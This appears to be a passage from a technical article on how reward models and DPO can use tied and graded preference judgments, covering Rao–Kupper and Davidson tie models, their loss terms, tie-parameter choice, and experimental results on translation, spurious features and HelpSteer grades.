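If both annotators judge the same pairs, using one threshold for both does little harm. When the true d is 1, a Rao–Kupper model fitted to their combined votes estimates it as 0.91. The harm is greater if they judge different pairs, as annotators often do. With a common threshold of 1.11, which matches their average tie rate on equal responses, the model estimates d as 0.52 for the cautious annotator's pairs and 1.40 for the decisive annotator's. The true d is 1 in both batches, so the gap between the estimates comes from the annotators rather than the responses.

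As with midpoints on a rating scale, the developer can estimate each annotator's habits only if several annotators have judged some of the same material. Estimates are also unreliable for annotators with few votes, since someone who cast ten votes without a tie would get an estimated threshold of zero. One solution is to assume that the thresholds come from a common distribution, which keeps an annotator's estimate near the average until there are enough votes to move it.

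A developer could also use separate parameters for code, factual questions and creative writing, or have the network predict the parameter from the prompt.

Ties provide evidence about the Davidson scores only if many pairs share a tie parameter ν. If every pair had its own ν, each ν would fit that pair's ties exactly, and the scores would be the same as if the ties had been dropped. With only one vote per pair, the developer couldn't estimate a separate ν for each pair.

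### What both models assume

In both models, ties are most likely at d = 0 and become steadily rarer as the score difference grows. Once the tie parameter is fixed, the tie rate depends only on d. Two excellent answers with equal scores therefore tie as often as two useless answers with equal scores. If an annotator chooses a tie because they can't evaluate a proof, or because one response is accurate and the other is kind, the model still treats the tie as evidence of a small reward difference.

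This assumption can also distort the scores of other pairs. Suppose a dataset contains the pair with 40 votes for A, 25 for B and 35 ties, and another with 8 for A, 5 for B and 87 ties. Fitted to each pair separately, the Davidson model gives d = 0.470 for both. With a shared ν, it gives 0.79 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second, and predicts tie rates of 60% and 62%, compared with observed rates of 35% and 87%. The model's tie rate is highest when the responses are equal, so no reward difference could explain why the second pair ties so much more often when A's lead among the untied votes is the same in both. Something else, such as a prompt that few annotators understood, must have caused many of those ties, and sharing ν turns its effect into a change in both scores.

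## Training on tied pairs

A developer can train a reward model on ties by turning either tie model into a loss function. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the tie model gives the annotator's answer. Pairs with a winner and tied pairs have different loss terms, but both train the same network.

### The win and tie terms

In the Rao–Kupper model, with d as the score of A minus the score of B, the terms are

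A wins: −log σ(d − α)

Tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1)

The win term is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. The winning response must lead by α to get the loss that the Bradley–Terry model gives at d = 0, so training on wins keeps pushing the scores apart for longer. The tie term adds the loss for a win by A to the loss for a win by B. As d grows, the first loss falls and the second rises, and their sum is lowest at d = 0.

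The last part of the tie term is a constant if θ is fixed, so it doesn't affect the scores. A developer who trains θ along with the network has to keep it, because without it the loss would always be lowest at θ = 1, even if most pairs were ties. Computing the tie term in this form is also safer than taking the logarithm of σ(d + α) − σ(d − α). At d = 20 and θ = 3, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to 1, so their difference is zero and the loss is infinite.

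In the Davidson model, the terms are

A wins: log Z − d/2

Tie: log Z − log ν

with Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν.

The slope of the tie term is how strongly one tie pulls d toward zero. It equals P(A wins) − P(B wins) in the Rao–Kupper model and half that difference in the Davidson model. With the 0.5 soft label, the slope is also half the difference, calculated from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The table uses θ = 3 and ν = 2, so that equal responses tie half the time in both tie models.

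| d | Tie, 0.5 label | Tie, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Davidson | Win, Bradley–Terry | Win, Rao–Kupper | Win, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

At d = 2, a tie pulls hardest in the Rao–Kupper model, at 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the soft label and 0.23 for the Davidson model. But wins also push harder in the Rao–Kupper model, so the pull of a tie has to be compared with the push of a win. One tie cancels about 3.2 wins for A with the soft label, 2.3 in the Rao–Kupper model and 0.9 in the Davidson model. At this distance, the probability of a tie is 25% in the Rao–Kupper model and 39% in the Davidson model, so a single tie is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, and a mistaken tie does less damage than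 it would with a 0.5 label.

When ν = 2 in the Davidson model, the probability that A wins simplifies to σ(d/2)², and the probability of a tie to 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). Apart from a constant, the losses for wins and ties are then exactly twice those of the Bradley–Terry model with a 0.5 label for ties, calculated at d/2. In theory, training with ν = 2 therefore gives the same reward model as training with 0.5 labels, except that every reward difference is twice as large, while other values of ν change more than the scale.

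Neither tie loss suits data with the ties already removed. Suppose 75% of the remaining votes on a pair favor A. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the reward difference is d = 1.10, but the Rao–Kupper loss with θ fixed at 3 gives 1.87, and the Davidson loss with ν fixed at 2 gives 2.20. With the tie parameter fixed, only a large reward difference can explain the missing ties. If the developer trains the parameter too, it moves toward θ = 1 or ν = 0, where both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

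### The same losses in DPO

Chen and colleagues added both tie models to DPO and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The loss terms stay the same, and d comes from log(π/π_ref), as in ordinary DPO.

A tie has no effect at the start of training, when d is 0 for every pair. If training on other pairs then makes A more probable relative to B than it was in the reference model, training on the tie reverses part of that change. The loss on a tie is lowest when the ratio of the two probabilities is the same as in the reference model, even if that model is ten times as likely to write A as B. This is reasonable if A is the more common way to phrase the same answer, but it won't help a developer who wants more varied answers.

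Clear preferences can move a model far from the reference model. With β = 0.1, if annotators pick A 75% of the time, the exact DPO solution multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by 3^10, or about 59,000. For a tied pair, the factor is 1. Ties therefore keep the model near the reference model, an effect that Chen and colleagues derive from the ideal DPO solution. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over text that the trained model generates.

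In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) also replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with a version that has a tie outcome, partly because ties are frequent and labels are noisy and inconsistent. A tie outcome helps with noise only if annotators use it when they are unsure. If an annotator picks the wrong winner, the pair still counts as a full win for the wrong response, and the Rao–Kupper loss trains the model toward that response more strongly than the Bradley–Terry loss does.

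### Results in translation, summarization and mathematics

Most of the detailed evidence on these losses comes from Chen and colleagues. For translation, they drew eight samples per sentence in the published version of the paper (32 in an earlier version) and treated the pairs with the closest automatic scores as ties. For summarization, they chose pairs to which a trained model gave similar rewards. They trained models at several values of β and compared quality at each level of KL divergence from the reference model. This is fairer than comparing single models, because a model can often gain quality by diverging further.

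Ordinary DPO lost quality when it had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner. The training records show that the model barely learned to separate the winners of tied pairs from the losers, and that it separated the responses in clear pairs much less than it did when trained without ties. The tied pairs also kept producing large gradients, so the model didn't settle.

DPO-RK and DPO-D trained on the same pairs without this loss. With θ = 3 and ν = 2 in the notation used here, both reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but at a lower KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, their quality was higher.

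The researchers also tested whether the trained models could distinguish ties from clear preferences in Chinese-to-English translations from a different year's test set. They used either the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model to classify each pair as a tie or a clear preference based on its reward difference. The table shows the results for β = 0.1.

| Training | Verdict from | Clear pairs correct | Ties correct | Overall |
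|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao–Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | Rao–Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| DPO-D, clear pairs and ties | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

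The overall figures weight ties and clear pairs equally, so calling every pair clear would score 50%. Each variant did best under its own rule, but much of the gain over training without ties also appeared in ordinary DPO. With β = 1.0, which keeps the model closer to its reference model, overall accuracy fell to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D.

The same model recognizes more ties under the Davidson rule, probably because that rule makes a tie the most likely outcome over a wider range of d. With ν = 2, that range extends to 1.39 on either side of zero. Under the other rule, with θ = 3, it extends only to 0.85. Accuracy on ties therefore depends partly on the rule, and a developer shouldn't compare accuracy figures obtained under different rules.

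The published version adds two experiments with other kinds of ties. In the first, a tie is a pair of translations that different automatic metrics rank in opposite orders. Both variants beat ordinary DPO on all the metrics, although the comparison uses each method's best result from five values of β. In the second, a language model attempted each of a set of grade-school math problems from the dataset GSM8K eight times. If all eight solutions were correct, two chosen at random formed a tied pair. The model answered 70.9% of the test problems correctly before this training, and both variants improved on ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute the gain to better preserving answers that were already correct, which fits with ties keeping a model near its starting point.

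The translation results are easier to interpret because ν = 2. At that value, DPO-D is ordinary DPO with a 0.5 label for ties, half the β, and a doubled loss, which acts much like a higher learning rate. The researchers varied β anyway, so DPO-D's better results than ordinary DPO on the same pairs mainly show that labeling ties 0.5 works better than picking a winner, not that a model needs a tie outcome. DPO-RK uses a different loss but gave results of similar quality, so the 0.5 label probably captures most of the benefit in this setting.

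### Using ties to remove unwanted cues

A reward model can learn to reward a feature that doesn't make a response better, such as length, because that feature often accompanies better responses in the training data. Researchers call this a spurious feature. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* argues that ordinary preference training gives such features some weight even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that training changes the weights only moderately.

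*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes. The preferred responses may have more of the feature on average; for example, they may tend to be longer. Differences in the feature may also correlate with differences in real quality, so the feature helps predict the winner. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind removes neither cause.

Ties can counteract spurious features if the two responses are equally good but differ in the spurious feature. Suppose a model adds 2 points of reward for each extra paragraph, and one of two equally good responses is a paragraph longer, so its reward is 2 points higher. Labeling the longer response the winner pushes this difference up with a strength of 0.12, while labeling the shorter one the winner pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. If a coin flip decides the label, the average push is toward zero with a strength of 0.38, the same as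 for a 0.5 label. Because the responses are equally good, the model can reduce the loss on such pairs only by giving length less weight.

The paper that proposed tie training tested it on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention center determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The tests kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

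| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties with small differences in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties with large differences in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Adding ties barely hurt performance on familiar data and greatly improved it when the correlation changed. The models trained with ties also saw more data, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because the two sets of ties were equally large and had different effects. In a separate test with a simpler neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the number of clear preferences rose from 2,000 to 128,000, but it reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs when ties made up a quarter of the data.

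In the last row of the table, the model did four points better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, although a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well in both tests. The gap may be due to chance or a difference in difficulty. It could also mean that the model had begun to count those details slightly against a hotel.

These results seem to conflict with the translation experiments, where ties harmed ordinary DPO. Both studies assigned each tied pair a winner, but the tie-training researchers chose it at random, while Chen and colleagues used small differences in a metric's scores. The hotel descriptions also share a few fixed features, so opposite labels on different pairs can cancel out. Translations vary in many more ways, and a model may learn each arbitrary label separately. A developer can avoid this risk by balancing each tied pair on its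 own, either by entering it in both directions or by giving it a 0.5 label.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* argues against inspecting near-ties more closely to record the slightly better response, because close calls are the judgments that spurious features are most likely to influence. If length sways the judge even a little, the recorded winners will tend to be longer, and training on them could worsen the bias toward length. A correct label also helps less as the responses approach equality. This counts against forcing annotators who report a tie to say which way they lean, at least as a source of training labels.

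Another option is to label ties against the unwanted feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does this when training a language model on new facts. Its ties are pairs with the same facts in different styles, and it labels the style that usually loses in the other pairs as the winner. It gives these labels enough weight to cancel the average difference in style at the start of training. If 80% of the pairs are clear preferences and 20% are ties, each tie counts four times as much as a clear preference. The study did not compare this method with random labels. Random or 0.5 labels stop pushing on the feature's weight once it reaches zero, whereas labels that always favor one style can leave a model biased against the other. Random and 0.5 labels also work on features that nobody has thought to measure, as long as some tied pairs differ in them.

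This depends on the two responses being about equally good. The theoretical and experimental results still hold for near-ties, but if an annotator reports a tie because they couldn't tell a correct proof from a flawed one, training on that tie also reduces the weight on correctness. Pairs that a developer builds by writing one answer in two styles are safer for this purpose than ties collected from annotators.

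### Where the ties came from

In nearly all these experiments, a metric, a model or the researchers decided which pairs were ties. To test the Rao–Kupper loss, Liu and colleagues had open-source language models label some pairs as ties in a preference dataset that had none. Models fine-tuned with the Rao–Kupper loss consistently outperformed those fine-tuned with the Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues call the lack of human-labeled ties the main limitation of their work, and attribute it to the scarcity of such datasets and the cost of annotation.

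Both tie models assume that ties come from small reward differences. When researchers create ties by picking the pairs with the closest metric scores, the data fits this assumption by construction. If they then evaluate the trained model with the same kind of metric, differences that the metric doesn't detect can't count against the method. Human ties also come from fatigue, missing expertise and conflicting strengths, so a loss that works on metric ties may do worse on human ties.

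Small differences between model scores are also poor evidence that people would call the pair a tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asked about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. Across ten reward models, the average difference between the two responses' scores was 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.36. One response lists common themes, such as the evil and temptations of London. The other describes the book as being about homelessness and poverty, then turns to what parents want for their children today. Many readers would prefer the list. The average may be zero because the reward models disagreed or failed to detect what separates the two responses.

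Language models can produce tied ratings cheaply. In UltraFeedback, automatic evaluators such as GPT-4 gave equal ratings to about 17% of the pairs. But as with human ratings, the number of ties depends partly on how coarse the scale is.

*Reward Lightning* is an exception because it trains its video reward model on human annotators' choices, including ties. It uses the Rao–Kupper loss with θ = 5, which gives two videos with equal rewards a two-thirds probability of tying. The loss should bring the rewards of tied videos close together while leaving large differences between clear winners and losers. To test whether the tie outcome itself helps with human ties, a developer would need to train one model with this loss and another with 0.5 labels on the same annotations, then have people judge the results.

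Most existing preference datasets contain only forced choices. For these, Liu and colleagues propose including the shrinkage given by their formula in the loss as an offset. For θ = 3 and d = 1, the formula predicts that a plain Bradley–Terry model would estimate 0.77, so the corrected loss for a win is −log σ(0.77) = 0.38 instead of −log σ(1) = 0.31. The larger loss pushes the scores further apart. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, at d = −1, the offset changes sign and lowers the loss from 1.31 to 1.15.

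The correction matters most when reward differences are small. In HH-RLHF, the average difference across the ten reward models was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs, where the offset is a sizeable part of the difference. But the correction can't identify which pairs annotators would have called ties. It changes the loss for every pair according to its score, so it mainly stretches the scale. Its accuracy also depends on θ and on whether annotators break ties at random.

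### Setting the tie parameter

Developers can fix the tie parameter in advance or estimate it from the data. Chen and colleagues used values at which equal responses tie half the time, and *Reward Lightning* used one at which they tie two-thirds of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead optimizes the parameter in both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

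If t is the tie rate for equally good responses, the matching values are

θ = (1 + t) / (1 − t) and ν = 2t / (1 − t).

The overall tie rate in a dataset is too low to use as t, the tie rate for equally good responses, because many pairs are not equally good. In a Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, a dataset in which the two responses in every pair differ in reward by 2 would have about 25% ties. Using 25% as t would give θ = 1.67 instead of 3.

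The placebo pairs described earlier, each consisting of two careful paraphrases of one answer, give a more direct estimate of θ. With 100 independent judgments, an observed tie rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so θ could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4. Annotators may also call ties more readily between paraphrases than between two equally good answers with different content, which would make the estimate too high.

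The table shows how much the choice matters for the pair with 40 votes for A, 25 for B and 35 ties. It gives the estimates of d when the developer fixes the parameter in advance. The second row uses the values that fit this pair exactly.

| Assumed tie rate for equal responses | θ | ν | d, Rao–Kupper | d, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 36% | 2.12 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
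| 50% | 3 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 67% | 5 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

If θ is too high, the model predicts more ties than the data contain, and training compensates by moving the scores apart. A stays ahead in every row, so this matters less to a developer who only needs a ranking. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences relative to β also matters, so a developer who compares two values of θ at the same β could mistake a change of scale for an improvement.

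Training the tie parameter together with the network is convenient, but it can fail if the network memorizes its training pairs. The network can then give every tied pair a difference of zero and every clear pair a very large one. The loss keeps falling as θ and the clear differences grow together, and the parameter no longer describes how annotators behave. This is less likely in chatbot rankings because each chatbot has one score and many votes. It is safer to keep the trained scores fixed and choose the θ or ν that makes the answers on a separate set of pairs most probable. If this value is much lower than the one learned in training, the network has probably memorized some of its ties.

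### Signs of failure in the reward differences

The reward differences on held-out pairs show whether the ties had the intended effect. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these differences for the translation models at β = 0.1, from the same experiments by Chen and colleagues.

| Training | Clear pairs: average | Clear pairs: standard deviation | Ties: average | Ties: standard deviation |
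|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear pairs and ties | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The average reward difference on tied pairs is close to zero for every model, even the one trained without ties, so the standard deviation is more informative. For the first model, the difference on a tied pair is typically further from zero than the average lead on clear pairs.

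A model could achieve a small spread on ties just by shrinking all its scores. Dividing the average lead on clear pairs by the standard deviation on ties removes this effect of scale. This ratio is 0.6 for ordinary DPO without ties and 0.5 with them, so adding ties made all the differences smaller without separating clear pairs from ties any better. The ratio is 2.2 for DPO-RK and 2.3 for DPO-D.

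If the model also predicts a tie as the most likely outcome for nearly all pairs with a clear preference, it has learned too little about quality. The tie parameter may be too high, or the training data may contain many ties between responses that differ in quality. The developer can check a sample of the tied pairs by hand before changing the parameter. If reward differences vary little on the training ties but widely on new ties, this suggests that the model has memorized the training ties.

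Developers can use tied pairs to check whether a reward model is biased toward a suspected feature, such as length. In each tied pair, they subtract the shorter response's score from the longer one's, then average the differences. If the average is 0.8, for example, the model rewards length, or something correlated with it, even where annotators found neither response better. Averaging A's score minus B's would hide this bias, because the order of A and B is usually random and the differences would cancel out.

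## Ties as the middle of a graded preference scale

The tie losses use only the direction of a preference, but many annotation forms also ask how strong it is. A typical five-point scale has the options "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the middle option in 148 of 821 comparisons. A developer can treat a tie as one grade among the others, either by turning each answer into a soft label or by fitting a model in which each answer covers a range of perceived reward differences.

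### A soft label for each answer

The first method gives each answer its own soft label and keeps the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows one possible set of labels and, for each label, the reward difference d that minimizes the loss for a single answer.

| Answer | Soft label | Loss lowest at d = |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A slightly better | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| About the same | 0.5 | 0 |
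| B slightly better | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| B much better | 0.05 | −2.94 |

When the model scores A 2 points above B, training on the answer "A slightly better" narrows the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.18. An ordinary win for A would widen it, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12.

The developer has to choose the numbers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats such labels as valid if their average for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the labels are 1 for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for B. The condition holds if 60% of annotators choose A and 40% call a tie. It also holds with 70% for A, 20% ties and 10% for B, so it doesn't determine how common ties are. The paper compares the condition to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds when the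 true weight was 1,198.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, adding a tie option may shift the average. In a Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and d = 1, the labels average 0.68, although 73% of annotators would pick A if they had to choose and followed their leanings. Second, the strength of a preference differs from the share of people who hold it. If everyone finds A slightly better, the true share is 100%, but the labels in the table average 0.7.

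To solve the second problem, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a clear meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. The researchers did not test the instruction on annotators.

If the condition holds, their theory favors finer labels. With unlimited data, every set of labels that is right on average leads to the same reward model. With limited data, coarse labels add noise. If 80% of people prefer A, a label of 0.8 is correct every time, while a label of 1 or 0 is correct only on average. The researchers prove that replacing two-way labels with finer ones never increases the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much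 worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. The proof doesn't show how much finer labels help.

### Experiments with simulated grades

To measure the benefit, Liu, Pan and colleagues generated labels with a large reward model, which they treated as the source of the true probabilities. They scaled down its reward differences because the raw probabilities were mostly close to 1. They trained two small language models, one Llama and one Gemma, as reward models. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

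| Training labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On new pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy.

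The simulation probably exaggerates the value of ties. When the large model gave A a 65% chance of being better, the two-way label favored B 35% of the time. The three-way label was a tie 70% of the time and a win for A otherwise, so it never favored B. Real annotators with a tie option still sometimes choose the worse response.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, each labeled 0.5. The last column gives Gemma's loss measured against the large model's probabilities. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

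| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

With only ties, the model can reach the lowest loss by giving every response the same score, so it learns nothing about quality. Accuracy shows no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties, so replacing up to three-quarters of the winners with ties did little harm. The loss changed much more. Without ties, Gemma was so overconfident that its probabilities were far worse than always predicting 50%, and replacing a quarter of the winners with ties was enough to correct this.

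### Ordered thresholds on the reward difference

The second method extends the Rao–Kupper model. The annotator perceives d plus logistic noise, as before, and chooses an answer according to where the result falls. A five-point scale with symmetric thresholds needs two of them, α₁ for leaving the middle and a larger α₂ for saying "much better":

P(A much better) = σ(d − α₂)

P(A slightly better) = σ(d − α₁) − σ(d − α₂)

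P(about the same) = σ(d + α₁) − σ(d − α₁)

P(B slightly better) = σ(−d − α₁) − σ(−d − α₂)

P(B much better) = σ(−d − α₂)

For example, let α₁ = 0.5, α₂ = 2 and d = 1. The chance of "A much better" is σ(−1), or 27%. The chance of at least "A slightly better" is σ(0.5), or 62%, which leaves 35% for "A slightly better" itself. The next table gives all five probabilities for this pair and two others.

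| d | A much better | A slightly better | About the same | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Merging the two grades on each side removes α₂. The first two formulas add up to σ(d − α₁), and the middle one stays the same, so the resulting three-answer model is the Rao–Kupper model with threshold α₁. If the scale has no middle grade, α₁ is zero.

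The loss for each answer is again the negative logarithm of its probability. The loss for "A slightly better" is lowest at d = (α₁ + α₂)/2, which is 1.25 here. "A much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as d grows. At d = 0, the loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50 for "slightly better" and 0.88 for "much better".

Five answers also let a developer test the model on a single pair, which three answers can't do. Take the 100 annotators of whom 40 preferred A, 25 preferred B and 35 called a tie, and suppose that 16 of A's supporters and 9 of B's said "much better". The threshold α₁ gives d = 0.35, as in the Rao–Kupper model. The same calculation on the "much better" answers gives d = 0.33, close to the first estimate. If 20 of A's supporters and only 3 of B's had said "much better", the second estimate would be 1.04. No single d could then fit both, perhaps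 because A has a quality that some annotators value highly and others ignore.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object to models of this kind because each extra grade adds a parameter that the developer has to tune. This matters less if the developer estimates the thresholds from the data, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Binary Preferences* by training them together with the network. Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to reflect what people prefer and doesn't need to predict how often they tie, which is reasonable for a developer who only wants a ranking.

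They keep the thresholds in order by defining each as the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. They also add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, because without it the thresholds and the rewards can grow together indefinitely, as θ can when a network memorizes its training pairs. In a training run without the penalty, both kept growing.

### How HelpSteer2-Preference uses strength

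Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordered thresholds on real grades from two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. How HelpSteer2 records ties affects what the results mean.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged each pair. They could rate either response as slightly better, better or much better, scored as 1, 2 or 3 in that direction. They could also mark both responses as invalid, but they could not rate them as equally good. The researchers left out this option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look for small differences.

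As in HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers averaged the three most similar votes and rounded the result. They discarded about 10% of the pairs because even these three votes were more than two points apart. Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an overall preference of 0. Since nobody could vote 0, these all come from split votes such as −1, −1 and 1. The middle of this scale therefore means weak disagreement between annotators, not that the two responses are equally good.

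After dropping these pairs, the researchers used the remaining grades, from m = 1 to m = 3, in two losses:

Margin loss: −log σ(d − m)

Scaled loss: −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a larger gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.7% on RewardBench when trained with the scaled loss, and 91.5% when trained with either the margin loss or plain Bradley–Terry.

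Neither loss can use a tie. When m = 0, the scaled loss is always zero, which has the same effect as dropping the pair, and the margin loss becomes the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which still requires a winner.

The annotators also rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a nonzero overall preference. This supports the earlier concern that responses with equal ratings may not tie when annotators compare them directly.

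### Results with ordered thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have kept the pairs with an overall preference of 0. Their HelpSteer2 experiments used 9,125 pairs for training and testing, whereas *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept 7,118, or 78% of that number. The ties in these experiments are therefore mostly split votes.

For each method, the table averages the scores of six reward models, trained from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on each of two datasets. RM-Bench, a second benchmark, includes pairs where the worse response has the more appealing style.

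| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Symmetric thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks and the best score in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. The lead is modest, and because every model used the same random seed, the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

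Soft labels did worst here, although they had worked well in simulations by Liu, Pan and colleagues. The simulated labels were right on average by construction, while a developer has to guess the numbers for real grades. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. Their experiments suggest that estimating the thresholds is safer, though better-chosen labels might have narrowed the gap.

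Reward models with thresholds that could differ between A and B averaged 75.1% on RewardBench, lower than those with symmetric thresholds. Symmetric thresholds are a natural choice if the developer randomizes which response is A and which is B. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This could be position bias, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Asymmetric thresholds could account for either effect, but in the second case they would remove a real difference in quality.

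### Comparing the size of errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared symmetric thresholds with plain Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, using the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. An error is a pair in which the model scores the worse response higher, and the error margin is the difference between the two scores.

| | Plain Bradley–Terry | Ordered thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
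| Mean error margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The researchers conclude that the second model is less confident when it is wrong. The 35% drop in errors is good evidence that grades helped. The margins are much harder to interpret because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the first model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its mean error margin to 0.50 without changing any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds also limits the rewards, as the researchers' training records show, and plain Bradley–Terry has no such limit. A fairer comparison would divide each model's mean error margin by its average lead on the pairs it ranks correctly.

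The model's grade predictions are also evidence about ordered thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. If the test pairs resemble the whole dataset, always predicting a tie would get about 22% exactly right and 55% within one grade. The model had therefore learned something about preference strength, but not much.

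Training with one of the simpler losses first and then fitting thresholds to the finished scores gave worse results. The best of these models predicted the exact grade for only 16.1% of the pairs, fewer than if it had always answered "tie". This suggests that the fits failed for some reason other than the separate training, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether developers have to train thresholds and rewards together.

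### Whether annotators repeat their grades

A grade is useful only if "much better" reflects a more stable preference than "slightly better". The table shows how often participants in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response again, grouped by the strength of their first answer. A repeated preference counts even if its strength changed.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
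|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 41% to 74% for slight preferences and from 60% to 84% for strong ones. Some of the answers that didn't repeat may also have become "about the same" instead of reversing.

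The first answer in all 75 repeated comparisons was a preference, so the study doesn't show how often people repeat a tie. If many ties became slight preferences the second time and slight preferences became ties, the two grades would mean nearly the same thing. A repeat test should include pairs that the annotator first called a tie.

Repeat rates can also help set soft labels. If an annotator who says "A slightly better" prefers A again only 59% of the time, a label of 0.7 or 0.75 is too confident. On these figures, the labels would be about 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.75 for "much better", or a little higher if some of the changed answers were ties. These labels measure how consistent one person is, not how many people agree.

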